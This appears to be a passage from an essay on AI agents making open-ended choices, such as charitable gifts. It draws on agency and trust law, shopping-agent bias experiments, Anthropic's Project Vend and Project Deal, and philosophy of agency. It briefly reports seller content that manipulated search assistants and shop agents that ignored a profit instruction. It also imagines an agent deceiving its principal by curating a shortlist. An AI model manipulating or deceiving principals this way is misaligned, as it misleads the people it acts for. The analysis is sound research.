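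More recent decisions and statutes have kept responsibility with people and companies. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a price that its customer-service chatbot had promised a passenger, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales noted that AI systems have no legal personality, but raised the possibility of granting it one day. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

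Legal scholars disagree about whether this should change. An article in *Communications of the ACM* argues for treating sophisticated programs as legal agents, chiefly to protect the people who use them and deal with them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply in effect that AI agents are fundamentally software. They use agency law to identify harms and look for engineering that prevents them. A human agent who exceeds his authority can face a penalty afterwards, but a payment interface can block any transfer above £5,000. Desai and Riedl still think developers have neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and want to bring those duties into model training.

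Whether the software is treated as a tool or an agent matters most when it goes beyond its instructions. Suppose the donor's agent pledges £20,000 to a charity in her name. If agency law applied, the pledge wouldn't bind her unless she had given the charity reason to believe the agent had authority, or she ratified the pledge. If the agent is her tool, the pledge looks like her own act, and she would probably have to argue that it was a mistake. The tool view can therefore make a principal responsible for more than she authorized, which is harsher than Hobbes's view.

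Garcia-Godinez gives a reason to doubt that software can have authority at all. On his account, proxies are not "mere instruments". Both principal and proxy must be capable of intentional action, and the proxy must accept the role because nobody can impose its rights and duties. The Restatement likewise requires the agent to consent. An AI agent may answer "Sure, I'll look into charities for you", but if it can't take on a duty, that reply is not an acceptance.

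If he is right, the donor has no proxy in his sense. But acceptance mainly explains why a proxy owes the principal something, and an act can take effect as the principal's even if the actor owes her nothing. The donor could set up a program that picks the hospice or the lifeboats at random and sends the money. The gift would be hers, although the program accepted nothing. The Restatement also separates the power to act from the duties that come with it. Any person can ordinarily be given the power to affect someone else's legal relations, and the actor's own capacity governs only how far the actor takes on duties and liabilities. This rule is about persons, but the same separation makes sense of software that has the power and none of the duties.

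The random program can only do what she has listed, but an AI agent can do things she hasn't. Somebody has to judge whether a charity she has never heard of fits what she asked for. A human proxy makes that judgment first and is responsible for it if it is wrong. Garcia-Godinez holds that an owner and an estate agent who knowingly sell a defective house share the blame. If an AI agent sells the house instead, the estate agent's share has to fall on the owner, on the company that built or runs the software, or on nobody.

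## What determines the choice when an AI agent is left to choose

The donor's instruction did not say which charity should get the £5,000, so something else determined which one the agent paid. There are four main candidates. The agent may have known what she cares about from her messages or past gifts. The developer that trained the model, or the deployer that built the service she uses, may have given it standing instructions, usually in a system prompt, which the model reads before anything the user types. Training may have disposed the model to favour some kinds of option. And the choice may have depended on an accident, such as which charity a search engine listed first.

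Researchers find out which factor determined a choice by changing one and holding the others fixed. Let the choice be c = f(p, s, m, a), where p is what the agent knows about the principal, s is the standing instructions, m is the model and a is the arrangement of the options. An agent tracks the principal's standard if c changes when p changes in a way that matters to the decision, and stays the same when only a changes. If c stays the same however much p varies, then with the other factors fixed, everyone who types "decide" will get the same choice, and it will suit any one of them only by chance.

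### Shopping for a typical person

Shopping is easy to study this way because experimenters can build the shop. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store and had AI agents buy from it. Each agent saw one page with eight products in two rows of four. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the customer had given no particular requirements and that it should use "your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person". The agents had only this vague standard and no information about the customer.

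For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Better products were therefore no more likely to be in the top row, so if agents bought more from that row, its position was the reason.

To measure each effect, Allouah and colleagues gave every product j a score U_j, the sum of the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and reviews. They fitted the scores so that the chance of buying j was exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k), summing over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to the score, so moving a product there multiplied its odds against any rival that did not move by e^1.224, or about 3.4. The table shows the effects of the fitted scores on a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the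 time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" badge from the store | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Its rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |

All the models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. But for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row raised a product's chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. The agents also favoured certain positions when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, so the screen layout can't be the whole explanation.

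In a simpler run that changed only the products' positions, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. If one watch is best for a typical person, an agent choosing on that basis should buy it nearly every time, wherever it appears on the page. If several are equally good, it can fairly buy any of them, but a place in the top row should not outweigh a large difference in price. The agents did not consistently do either. Two things unrelated to the customer, the company whose model she used and the order of the products on the page, partly determined which watch she got.

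The choice could also change after a model update. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and products gained and lost large shares of sales. The same request could have led to a different purchase after the update, even if neither the customer nor the shop had changed anything.

Sellers can also influence the choice. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. Three quarters of these rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share of sales by 23.6 percentage points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes work in which content crafted for sellers' pages led search assistants to promote one seller and discredit its competitors. A charity could rewrite its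 website in the same way, and the donor would have no reason to suspect it from her agent's report.

Other experiments have found similar effects in less controlled settings. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), the Magentic Marketplace study found that agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studies agents that search the web for their own options. It compares items that satisfy a request equally well, controls for their position, and then swaps the source names while keeping the content the same, to test whether the agent's choice follows the name. Choosing by name harms a donor if the agent passes over the better of two malaria charities because a less famous website recommended it, but not if the charities are equally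 good.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

An agent that buys a more expensive product may have made a mistake, or it may be weighing something other than price. Allouah and colleagues separated the two by offering products that were identical except that one was cheaper, so choosing any other was a mistake. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper product over 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. When the products instead differed only in that one was rated 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials.

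These mistakes became rarer as the difference grew. Newer models also made fewer of them, so current models may well do better than these figures from 2025 or earlier.

Other mistakes come from missing a fact about the world. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a café and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, the agent suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The order was probably a mistake whatever the owners wanted.

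The effect of position is harder to classify. If an agent buys a decent watch because it was in the top row, the customer may be happy with it, so that one purchase may not contain a mistake. It doesn't show a preference about watches either. The effect appears only when someone repeats the purchase with the order changed, and the donor sees only one payment. She could check for it by asking the agent to list the charities it is considering, then giving the list to several fresh copies of the agent in different orders. If they pick different charities, where her money goes depends on the order. If they all pick the eye charity, the order isn't responsible, but she still won't know whether they chose it for her reasons.

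### What training favours

If every copy of a model makes the same choice, the cause could be the model's training. *Utility Engineering* (2025) claims that language models have "coherent, emergent value systems" that do more than repeat biases in their training data. In its method, a model chooses repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, and its choices are used to calculate a utility, or numerical score, for each outcome. If the model's preferences are coherent, then when it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C, and one set of scores can account for its choices.

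The scores also show the model's exchange rates, meaning how much of one good it treats as equal to a given amount of another, and how much it discounts later benefits. A donor who types "do some good with it" specifies neither. An agent with a stable exchange rate between restoring sight and saving a child's life would use that rate for every donor who didn't specify one.

A forced choice produces a score even when the model, given the option, would have asked a question or said that it depends. The order of the options can also affect the choice. Experimenters can show each pair in both orders and average the results, but then a model that always picks the first option gets the same score as one that is indifferent. A model's answers about hypothetical outcomes may also differ from what it does when given £5,000 and a list of charities. So the scores are evidence of a disposition, but they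 don't establish whether that disposition is an end of the agent's own.

In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tested decisions closer to those people actually delegate. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two options. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it or stop production to find the source. In every dilemma, one option fitted the values that AI companies say they train for, such as safety, honesty and privacy, while the other served an ordinary business aim. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times without added pressure and 50 times under each of three pressures: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals.

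Without pressure, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave 1,000 answers and chose the option that fitted those values every time. Under pressure, GPT's majority answer changed in 15 of 60 cases and Claude's in 1 of 60.

To see whether training caused this, Park compared Meta's small Llama 3.1 model before and after the company trained it to follow instructions and behave well. Without pressure, the earlier version chose the values option 49% of the time and the later one 89%. Pressure switched the earlier version's answer in 20 of the 30 dilemmas where it had initially favoured that option, and the later version's in 5 of 57.

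Park explains this with a budget for how far a prompt can move a model from its default. If the model picks an option with probability p when nobody presses it, the least it must move to reach an even split is

κ = ½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))).

This is zero when p is one half, about 0.51 when p is 0.9 and about 1.61 when p is 0.99. There may therefore be no prompt that can change the choice of a model with a strong default. Pressure switched the trained Llama's choice in two of the four dilemmas with κ below 0.3 and in none of the nine with κ above 1. But almost any theory would predict that a model that picks an option 55% of the time is easier to sway than one that always picks it, and nobody can observe the budget. The earlier Llama's near-even split may also be partly guessing, in which case some of its flexibility is noise.

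Park's result also may not show a failure to track the principal. None of the pressures included a standard, such as "we accept any contamination below the legal limit, so choose on cost". They described the company's situation or reminded the model of its shareholders. A manager in a crisis may still want to know why the contamination is rising, so a model that doesn't change its choice under these pressures could be applying limits that most managers take for granted.

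That defence is weaker where the models disagree. In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, pressure changed GPT's answer in 78% of cases and Claude's in 11%. Both models faced the same companies, crises and rivals, so the principal's needs can't explain the difference.

Park's other experiment had the two versions of Llama rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. Before training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Nobody had specified whose interests the firm served. Training changed the default ranking, and a firm that let the model decide would have adopted the new ranking without being told what it was.

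Park calls this *stacked delegation*. An organisation delegates a judgement to a system whose limits the vendor has already set, and the organisation can neither inspect nor renegotiate those limits. It can write prompts, and its staff can word their questions carefully, but only within them. The donor is in the same position. The developer's decisions about training may have influenced how the agent weighs strangers abroad against people in her town, even though the developer never chose the eye charity or thought about her.

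Deployers can influence a choice much more directly, through the system prompt. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested an AI assistant that helped people pick an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers wrote its system prompt and, in some versions, gave it persuasive objectives. Afterwards they asked the shoppers whether they had noticed any bias and towards which books, a sensible question because shoppers see the conversation but not the prompt. If a donation app's prompt told its agent to favour charities that pay the app a fee, donors could object as they would to a commission. They would have less reason to object to a trained disposition that nobody intended, though it could send their money to the same charities.

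### Agents that run shops

In the shopping experiments, agents made one choice at a time. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs instead had Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The system prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, instructed it to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Claudius had wide discretion over stock and prices, but anyone could check the accounts to see whether it made a profit.

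Claudius lost money. The first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, was good at finding suppliers of unusual things that staff asked for, but staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius."

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models ran the shop with better tools and another AI agent acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs it only part. Anthropic notes that the two agents had the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots.

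Claudius also made ordinary mistakes because it lacked information. It and the chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery months later, which a 1958 American law bans. They cancelled when an employee told them about the law. The generosity was more persistent. When discounts became harder to give, much of it came back as refunds and credits.

Anthropic suspects that this came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, a trained disposition made the agent depart from a standard that its principal had written down. Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but it is hard to say how much each change contributed, because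 Anthropic made several at once and the staff were also getting bored of haggling.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within a year the project had grown into AI-run shops and cafés. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told an agent named Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna chose the concept, found the stock, set the prices, hired staff and commissioned a mural. When Good Morning America covered the shop, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken in $2,000, and the lease cost about $7,500 a month. The goal of turning a profit could show that the shop was doing badly, but it gave Luna little basis for choosing what kind of shop to open, so Luna had to decide that some other way.

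We can't tell from a single shop whether another agent would have opened the same one. Andon Labs also gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a radio station each, with the same starting prompt, $20 and control over music, programming and money. After six months the results ranged "from competent to unhinged", according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. This suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, but with one station per model, we can't separate the model's effect from luck. Four stations run by the same model might also have turned out very differently, because over a long run an agent keeps reading its own earlier work, so one odd choice in the first week can influence everything after it.

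### Telling the agent more

If the donor writes down a standard, the agent's choice usually changes, though some standards work better than others. When Allouah and colleagues named a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models they tested almost never bought the wrong thing. Agents told to ignore position still favoured the top of the page. Agents told to prioritise price became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the store's "Overall Pick" badge, although position still had some effect.

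The instruction to ignore position may have failed because it gave the agent an influence to resist but no other reason to prefer one product to another. Price, by contrast, gives the agent a way to compare every product on the page. If so, telling the agent to "rank them by lives saved per pound" will help the donor more than telling it to "be impartial".

She could also tell the agent about herself. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded with each other for a week without consulting anybody. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees were broadly satisfied with how their agents represented them.

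One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had learned his taste very well from a short conversation, but not what he had. A longer profile would help, up to a point. *A Cue's Hidden Price* mentions a benchmark of 31,865 real shopping sessions on which models given only a prompt were poor at predicting what shoppers did next.

The agents followed some personal instructions much better than others. One employee asked his agent to act like a dramatic, exasperated cowboy, and it did so throughout. People who asked for hard bargaining did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The model made more difference to prices. Anthropic secretly ran other versions of the market in which some people had its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus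 sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The participants were Anthropic staff who had volunteered, but their ratings still give the donor a reason not to treat being pleased with her gift as proof that the agent chose well.

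One employee told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5 and left the choice to the agent. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility", a phrase from the seller's advertisement, were just the kind of delightfully weird thing it would want.

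## When the agent is acting for itself

The employee who told her agent to buy itself a gift had no stake in what it picked. She let it spend the money, but nobody would say that it chose the ping-pong balls on her behalf. Perhaps any instruction that leaves enough open has the same result, and the agent no longer acts for its principal. English judges stated a version of this idea more than two centuries ago in a dispute over a woman's estate.

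### The bishop and the next of kin

In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds property for the benefit of others or for a purpose. In *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* (1804), heard in the High Court of Chancery, a woman had left her personal estate to the bishop on trust. He was to pay her debts and legacies and give the rest to "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. Her next of kin, who would inherit whatever the will failed to give away, sued for the rest. The bishop said he claimed none of it for himself.

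The family's lawyers argued that nobody could tell what the words covered, since people had once counted gladiator fights as liberality and might now count a public exhibition of pictures. The judge, Sir William Grant, agreed that the gift failed. The International Tax Planning Association's guide *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* quotes his reason: "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership and not trust". If no court could ever tell the bishop that he had spent the money wrongly, he was in effect its owner, which she had not intended. The money therefore went to her family. On appeal in 1805, Lord Eldon added that a court must be able to review what a trustee does, and to carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies.

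"Do some good with it" is very close to the will in *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*. The donor doesn't expect her agent to keep the £5,000, just as the woman didn't expect the bishop to keep her estate, and "good" is no easier to define than "benevolence". "Research and decide which charity" would have been safe, because Grant accepted in that case that a gift for charitable purposes does not fail, however general it is.

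In *Chichester Diocesan Foundation v Simpson and others* (1944), a man had left the rest of his estate to "charitable or benevolent" objects that his executors were to select. They had already divided over a quarter of a million pounds among some 140 institutions, all of which could properly be called both charitable and benevolent, when his next of kin sued. The House of Lords held the gift void because "benevolent" was too vague and "or" let the executors spend everything on benevolent objects that were not charitable. The gift would have been valid if he had written "and". According to Palmer's *Private Trusts for Indefinite Beneficiaries* (1972), the executors became personally liable to the family for the money they had distributed.

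The question was what the will would have let the executors do, so nobody had to show that they chose badly. Similarly, if the donor is delighted with the eye clinics, she can't tell from that whether her instruction would have given her any grounds for complaint had she hated them.

Charity passes the test, though it is a broad idea, because by 1944 courts had spent centuries deciding what counted as charitable and could tell when an executor had wrongly paid for something else. The law's list of charitable purposes grew out of a 1601 statute that included schools, bridges, ports and churches, and another judge guessed that "not one man in a thousand understands" the legal meaning of the word.

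### Having someone else make your will

Another of the Lords' objections was about who chooses the beneficiaries. Lord Macmillan said, "The choice of beneficiaries must be the testator's own choice" (the testator is the person who makes the will). On his view, trustees may select individuals from a class the testator has defined, but they may not decide for him who should inherit.

The High Court of Australia applied this rule in *Tatham v Huxtable* (1950). Joseph Tatham's will let his executor, Edgar Huxtable, distribute what was left of his estate among the beneficiaries it named, or to others who Huxtable thought deserved consideration for their service to Tatham. Two of the three judges struck out the clause. Justice Kitto objected that the standard was "none other than the executor's own opinion", and that nothing in the will guided that opinion.

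Chief Justice Latham dissented because he thought Huxtable had more freedom than that. The will also left Huxtable £50 and £25, so in Latham's view he was a named beneficiary and could give himself the whole remainder. Such a power is "equivalent to property", so Latham concluded that Tatham had himself chosen Huxtable.

Oddly, under the Australian judges' approach, wider discretion doesn't always make a grant less valid. A will may let someone choose recipients from a class it defines, and it may also give that person everything outright. But a clause fails if it lets him give the money to people of his own choosing without letting him keep it.

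A 2016 English case involved a grant at the far end of this range. Jason Steed wrote his own will, giving his father authority "to dispose of all my possessions and affairs as he feels appropriate". If the will failed, everything would go to Steed's young daughter. Her lawyer argued that Steed had only given his father the job of choosing who should inherit. Dickinson, who was the father's barrister, and Dzameh (2016) explain in *At your disposal?* why the judge rejected this. Owners can dispose of their things as they feel appropriate, so the words described ownership. The witnesses to the will also said Steed meant everything to go to his father. The judge added that an outright gift delegates nothing, even if the giver expects the recipient to pass it on.

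"Do what you like with it" sounds a lot like Steed's will, but his father could own the estate, whereas an AI agent has no legal personality and can't own £5,000. If the donor says these words to a friend, she has probably made a gift, but if she types them to her agent, the money is still hers until the agent sends it somewhere.

Other judges see nothing wrong with delegating a will's choices. In *Re Beatty* (1990), Justice Hoffmann called the rule against it "a chimera, a shadow cast by the rule of certainty". He held that if a living person could validly give someone a power to choose who benefits, a will could give the same power. On his view, such gifts fail only when their terms are too uncertain.

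Palmer describes an older objection to *Morice*, which the American legal scholar Ames raised in 1892. Ames argued that if the trustee is willing to do what the dead person asked, the gift should not fail just because nobody could have forced him to. The bishop could have spent the money on good causes, but the next of kin got it instead.

Courts and legislatures have since moved some way towards Ames. In *McPhail v Doulton* (1970), trustees had to choose among a company's present and former staff, their relatives and their dependants. The House of Lords held that such a trust can be valid even if nobody can list everyone eligible, as long as it is certain whether any given person is eligible. If the trustees did nothing, a court could appoint new ones or approve a scheme for sharing out the money. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 402*, part of that state's trust law, lets a trustee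 choose from an indefinite class. If he doesn't choose within a reasonable time, the property goes to whoever would have received it if he had never had that power.

Someone with wide discretion can still be a trustee, but it is harder to be one without an enforceable duty. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), quoted in Morris (2020), *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*, the Court of Appeal said that trustees owe their beneficiaries an "irreducible core of obligations", and that there is no trust if the beneficiaries cannot enforce any. The core is small enough that the court upheld a clause in the trust deed excusing the trustee from liability for everything short of actual fraud. A trustee may therefore have very wide discretion, and may even be careless without being liable, but must act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries.

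The terms of a grant of discretion matter more in a will than in the donor's case, because the donor can read the agent's shortlist and call off the whole process, while the dead can't object to a choice.

### Four tests

The legal cases suggest two signs that an agent is acting for itself. One is that the principal has no standard on which to base a complaint, which was Grant's worry about the bishop. The other is that the agent has no duty to answer to the principal, so the irreducible core of obligations is missing.

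Two more signs concern how the agent chooses. Its reasons for choosing an option may not come from the principal, or it might make the same choice even if her wishes were different. The experiments on AI agents test for the second sign by varying the customer's instructions while keeping the shop the same.

The test of reasons must be limited to an agent's reasons for doing a job in a particular way, not its reasons for taking the job. A gardener may mow a lawn only for the wages, but he isn't acting for himself when he leaves a strip of wild flowers uncut because the owner likes it.

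| Case | Could the principal complain by some standard? | Do the reasons for the choice come from the principal? | Must the agent answer to the principal? | Would the choice follow the principal's wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge whom a government appoints | Yes, she can get the law wrong | Yes, if the law counts as the state's reasons | In part, through published reasons and appeals, but not to the minister | No |
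| An artist whom a patron pays to paint anything | Only if she delivers no painting, or a careless one | No | Only for delivering it | No |
| A research fellow whom a college pays to study anything | Only if she does no real research | No | Yes, in a yearly report | No |
| "Do some good with it" | Yes, if the money helps nobody | In part, since the agent supplies the idea of good | Yes | It should |
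| "Do what you like with it" | Hardly, beyond limits such as the law | No | Yes, if the money is still hers | Not unless the agent likes to please her |

The judge is a problem for the test of wishes. If the minister who appointed her badly wants a defendant convicted and she ignores this, she is doing her job, not acting for herself. The test could count only wishes expressed in the proper form, so that her decisions should change when Parliament changes the law. It would then agree with the test of complaint, but only because it would have become a test of whether she follows her standard. The same problem arises in a simpler case, where the donor says "pick any of these three" and the agent draws lots. If the donor secretly prefers the hospice, that won't affect the result, yet the agent has done what she asked.

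When the artist decides what to paint, she fails nearly every test, but her patron has no reason to be unhappy. He wanted the picture she would make if nobody interfered. Even if he had preferred a painting of a harbour, he would have wanted that preference not to influence her. So an agent can act for itself because the principal intended it to, and in doing so it carries out the principal's intention.

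The tests give different results for the research fellow. She chooses her subject for her own reasons, regardless of the college's tastes, but every summer she has to tell the college what she has done with its money. She seems to act for herself in choosing what to study and to answer to the college for whether she studies at all. So whether she is acting for herself depends on which of her decisions we mean.

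Steed's father is the reverse case. He received the estate with no standard to follow and no duty to anybody. If he always asks himself what his son would have wanted, and spends the money on his granddaughter for that reason, his reasons come from his son, and he would have acted differently had his son's wishes been different. In law he is dealing with his own property, but in every other way he is still acting for his son. An embezzling trustee is his opposite, since he has both a standard and an enforceable duty but takes the money for himself.

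"Acting for itself" can describe what the principal granted or what the agent does with the grant. The tests of complaint and answerability are about the grant. A principal can end the delegation by giving up her standard and her right to an account, as Steed did, but not just by giving the agent a long list of options. The tests of reasons and wishes are about the agent's conduct, and it can fail them under any instruction. For example, an agent told to "pay £50 a month to the hospice" could fail them by secretly sending the money to a recipient it prefers.

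Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies an AI agent as delegated as long as somebody holds a revocable authorization over it, and as autonomous if nobody does. Who owns the agent and where its goals came from make no difference, so an agent whose goals somebody else wrote is still autonomous if nobody can revoke its authorization. Ferreira's examples are a program that learns a game by playing itself, which is autonomous, and one that completes a coding task for a developer, which is delegated.

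By this rule, the donor's agent is still her delegate under "do what you like with it", because she can withdraw the instruction. That fits the law, under which the money remains hers. But her power to revoke does little to protect her if the agent finishes in ten minutes. The rule shows whether there is a delegation and who must answer for it, but not whether the agent is keeping to it, since an embezzler also has a principal who could dismiss him. An agent that still pays the eye clinics after she has said "I meant people round here" has stopped acting for her, however open her instruction was.

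### Whether an AI agent has ends of its own

An agent that has stopped acting for the donor may just be malfunctioning. It acts for itself only if it has ends of its own.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that others can force me to do things that serve an end but can't force me to have that end, because only I can make something my end. A mother can make her son practise the piano every day, but she can't make playing well his goal. If AI agents can set ends, then the donor can't give her agent an end by instructing it, and can only invite the agent to adopt hers. If they can't, her agent can't act for itself however much she leaves open.

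Training complicates this because it changes what a model is disposed to do rather than forcing it to act. For Kant, setting an end is an act of freedom, and a disposition that a company produced by adjusting a model's parameters doesn't seem freely set. But nobody chooses their upbringing either. The son may come to love music only because of those hours of practice, and most of us would still call music his own end. He could think it over and give it up, though, and it is unclear whether a model can do that with a trained disposition or only produce text about doing so.

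Castelfranchi's account is less demanding. In his 1995 paper *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, he held that an agent is autonomous about its goals if it has goals of its own and adopts someone else's only because it thinks doing so will serve its own. For example, a shop assistant fetches a customer's size because she wants to keep her job. An agent that adopted any goal anyone typed, for no further reason, would not be autonomous in this sense. AI agents refuse some requests, so something affects which goals they adopt. It might be a general goal of being helpful without doing harm. If so, an AI agent could be autonomous about its goals even while doing exactly what the donor says.

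Castelfranchi doesn't require an agent to have chosen its most basic goals, but Kant's idea of setting an end seems to require this. An AI agent could therefore have its own goals in Castelfranchi's sense without having any ends in Kant's.

Philosophers who write about current systems are divided in a similar way. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which combine a language model with memory and planning, have beliefs and desires according to the leading theories of belief and desire. Their argument is roughly that such a system stores goals, forms plans from them and acts on the plans, and that much of its behaviour is easiest to predict by assuming it wants things. They had in mind systems like the simulated town that Stanford researchers built in 2023. The researchers gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and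 it invited the others.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros reach the opposite conclusion about language models such as ChatGPT. They think an autonomous agent must generate its own norms or goals, and its activity must help make it what it is, as a living thing's activity keeps it alive. A language model does neither, and they call it a "library-that-talks".

Both sides can accept the facts about the party. A researcher wrote the goal, and the program pursued it flexibly over many steps. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case depends mostly on how the program pursues the goal, and Barandiaran and Almendros's on where the goal comes from. For a donor who wants to know whether her agent will stick to its choice when she objects, the way it pursues a goal is more useful information. If she wants to know whether anybody's values lie behind the choice, she needs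 to know where they came from. (Barandiaran and Almendros are also discussing a chat model, and an agent that keeps its own notes for months is affected by its own activity in a way that a single conversation isn't.)

AI agents' choices don't strongly support either view. When discounts became harder to give, the agent that ran Anthropic's shop kept being generous in new ways, as a person who cared about generosity might. But some shopping agents favoured products in certain rows, and they were not pursuing any end by doing so. The agent that bought the ping-pong balls explained its taste partly in words from the seller's advertisement.

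If AI agents have no ends of their own, an agent that a donor tells to "do what you like with" some money has no preferences to act on, but the money still goes somewhere. Training, the system prompt and chance determine whatever the donor left open. The developer has the most lasting influence, because its training affects the outcome for every donor who expresses no view.

The developer isn't quite acting in the agent's place, since nobody at the company has heard of the donor and she didn't authorize the company to choose. If the company had trained the agent to favour charities that paid the company, it would be acting for itself with her money. More often the choice reflects a default that nobody picked with her gift in mind, so nobody's own reasons explain why the £5,000 goes to eye clinics.

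When the bishop's power failed, the money went back to the family, and the Massachusetts rule does something similar when a trustee doesn't use a power. An agent without ends could treat "do what you like with it" the same way, by telling the donor it has no preference and asking what she cares about. If she insists that it go ahead, drawing lots among registered charities would be more candid than ranking them, because a ranking would make the agent's default look like a judgement.

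### Settling the end together

If the agent does ask, the conversation may lead to an aim that neither of them had at the start. Suppose the donor types "do some good with it", the agent asks what has mattered to her lately, and she says that her father died in hospital although he wanted to be at home. The agent finds that the hospice on Mill Road runs a night nursing service and that most requests for it go unmet. The donor hadn't known that, and says she doesn't want to pay for a building, so the agent suggests a gift for night nurses only. By the end, she wants the money to help people in her town die at home.

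The donor and the agent seem to be making up their minds together, as two people might. The donor has not simply left the decision to the agent, and the agent hasn't acted for itself. Bratman would explain this kind of joint decision by a shared intention, but whether the donor and the agent have one depends on what they are supposed to be doing together. That may be working out where the money should go, but it can't be giving, since the gift is the donor's alone.

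Bratman requires each party to intend that they do the activity together, and to intend that this happen partly because of the other's intention. The donor meets this condition if she wants the agent's view as a contribution that could change her mind, but not if she is using the agent as a search engine. The agent meets it only if it has intentions, or if having states that play the same role in planning is enough.

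An AI agent may meet this condition even if it lacks ends in Kant's sense. People share intentions with colleagues who take part only because their boss sent them. A junior architect can work out the layout of a kitchen with its owner, fully intending that they find a good one, without caring about kitchens.

Their plans also have to mesh without either deceiving the other. The donor leans towards charities in her own town, and the agent may be inclined to rank charities by lives saved. If it argues for a malaria charity and then gives way, or persuades her, their plans mesh in the right way. If it leaves two good local charities off the list to make the malaria charity look better, it has tricked her, and they have no shared intention even if she ends up pleased. An agent can also fail by being too agreeable. If it drops every suggestion as soon as she hesitates, it has no plan for hers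 to mesh with, and she is in effect deciding alone with better information.

The condition that each keeps the intention only as long as the other does causes less trouble here than it would if the donor and the agent were giving together. If the agent crashes, the donor will still give her money away, but she can't go on working out how to give it with the agent, so that joint activity ends. She can also end it by losing interest. The two are still unequal, since only she can decide to pay, and Bratman's theory leaves out groups in which one member has authority over another. But her authority over the payment needn't extend to the discussion. A couple can plan a holiday together when only one of them has any money, as long as that person doesn't use the money to settle every disagreement.

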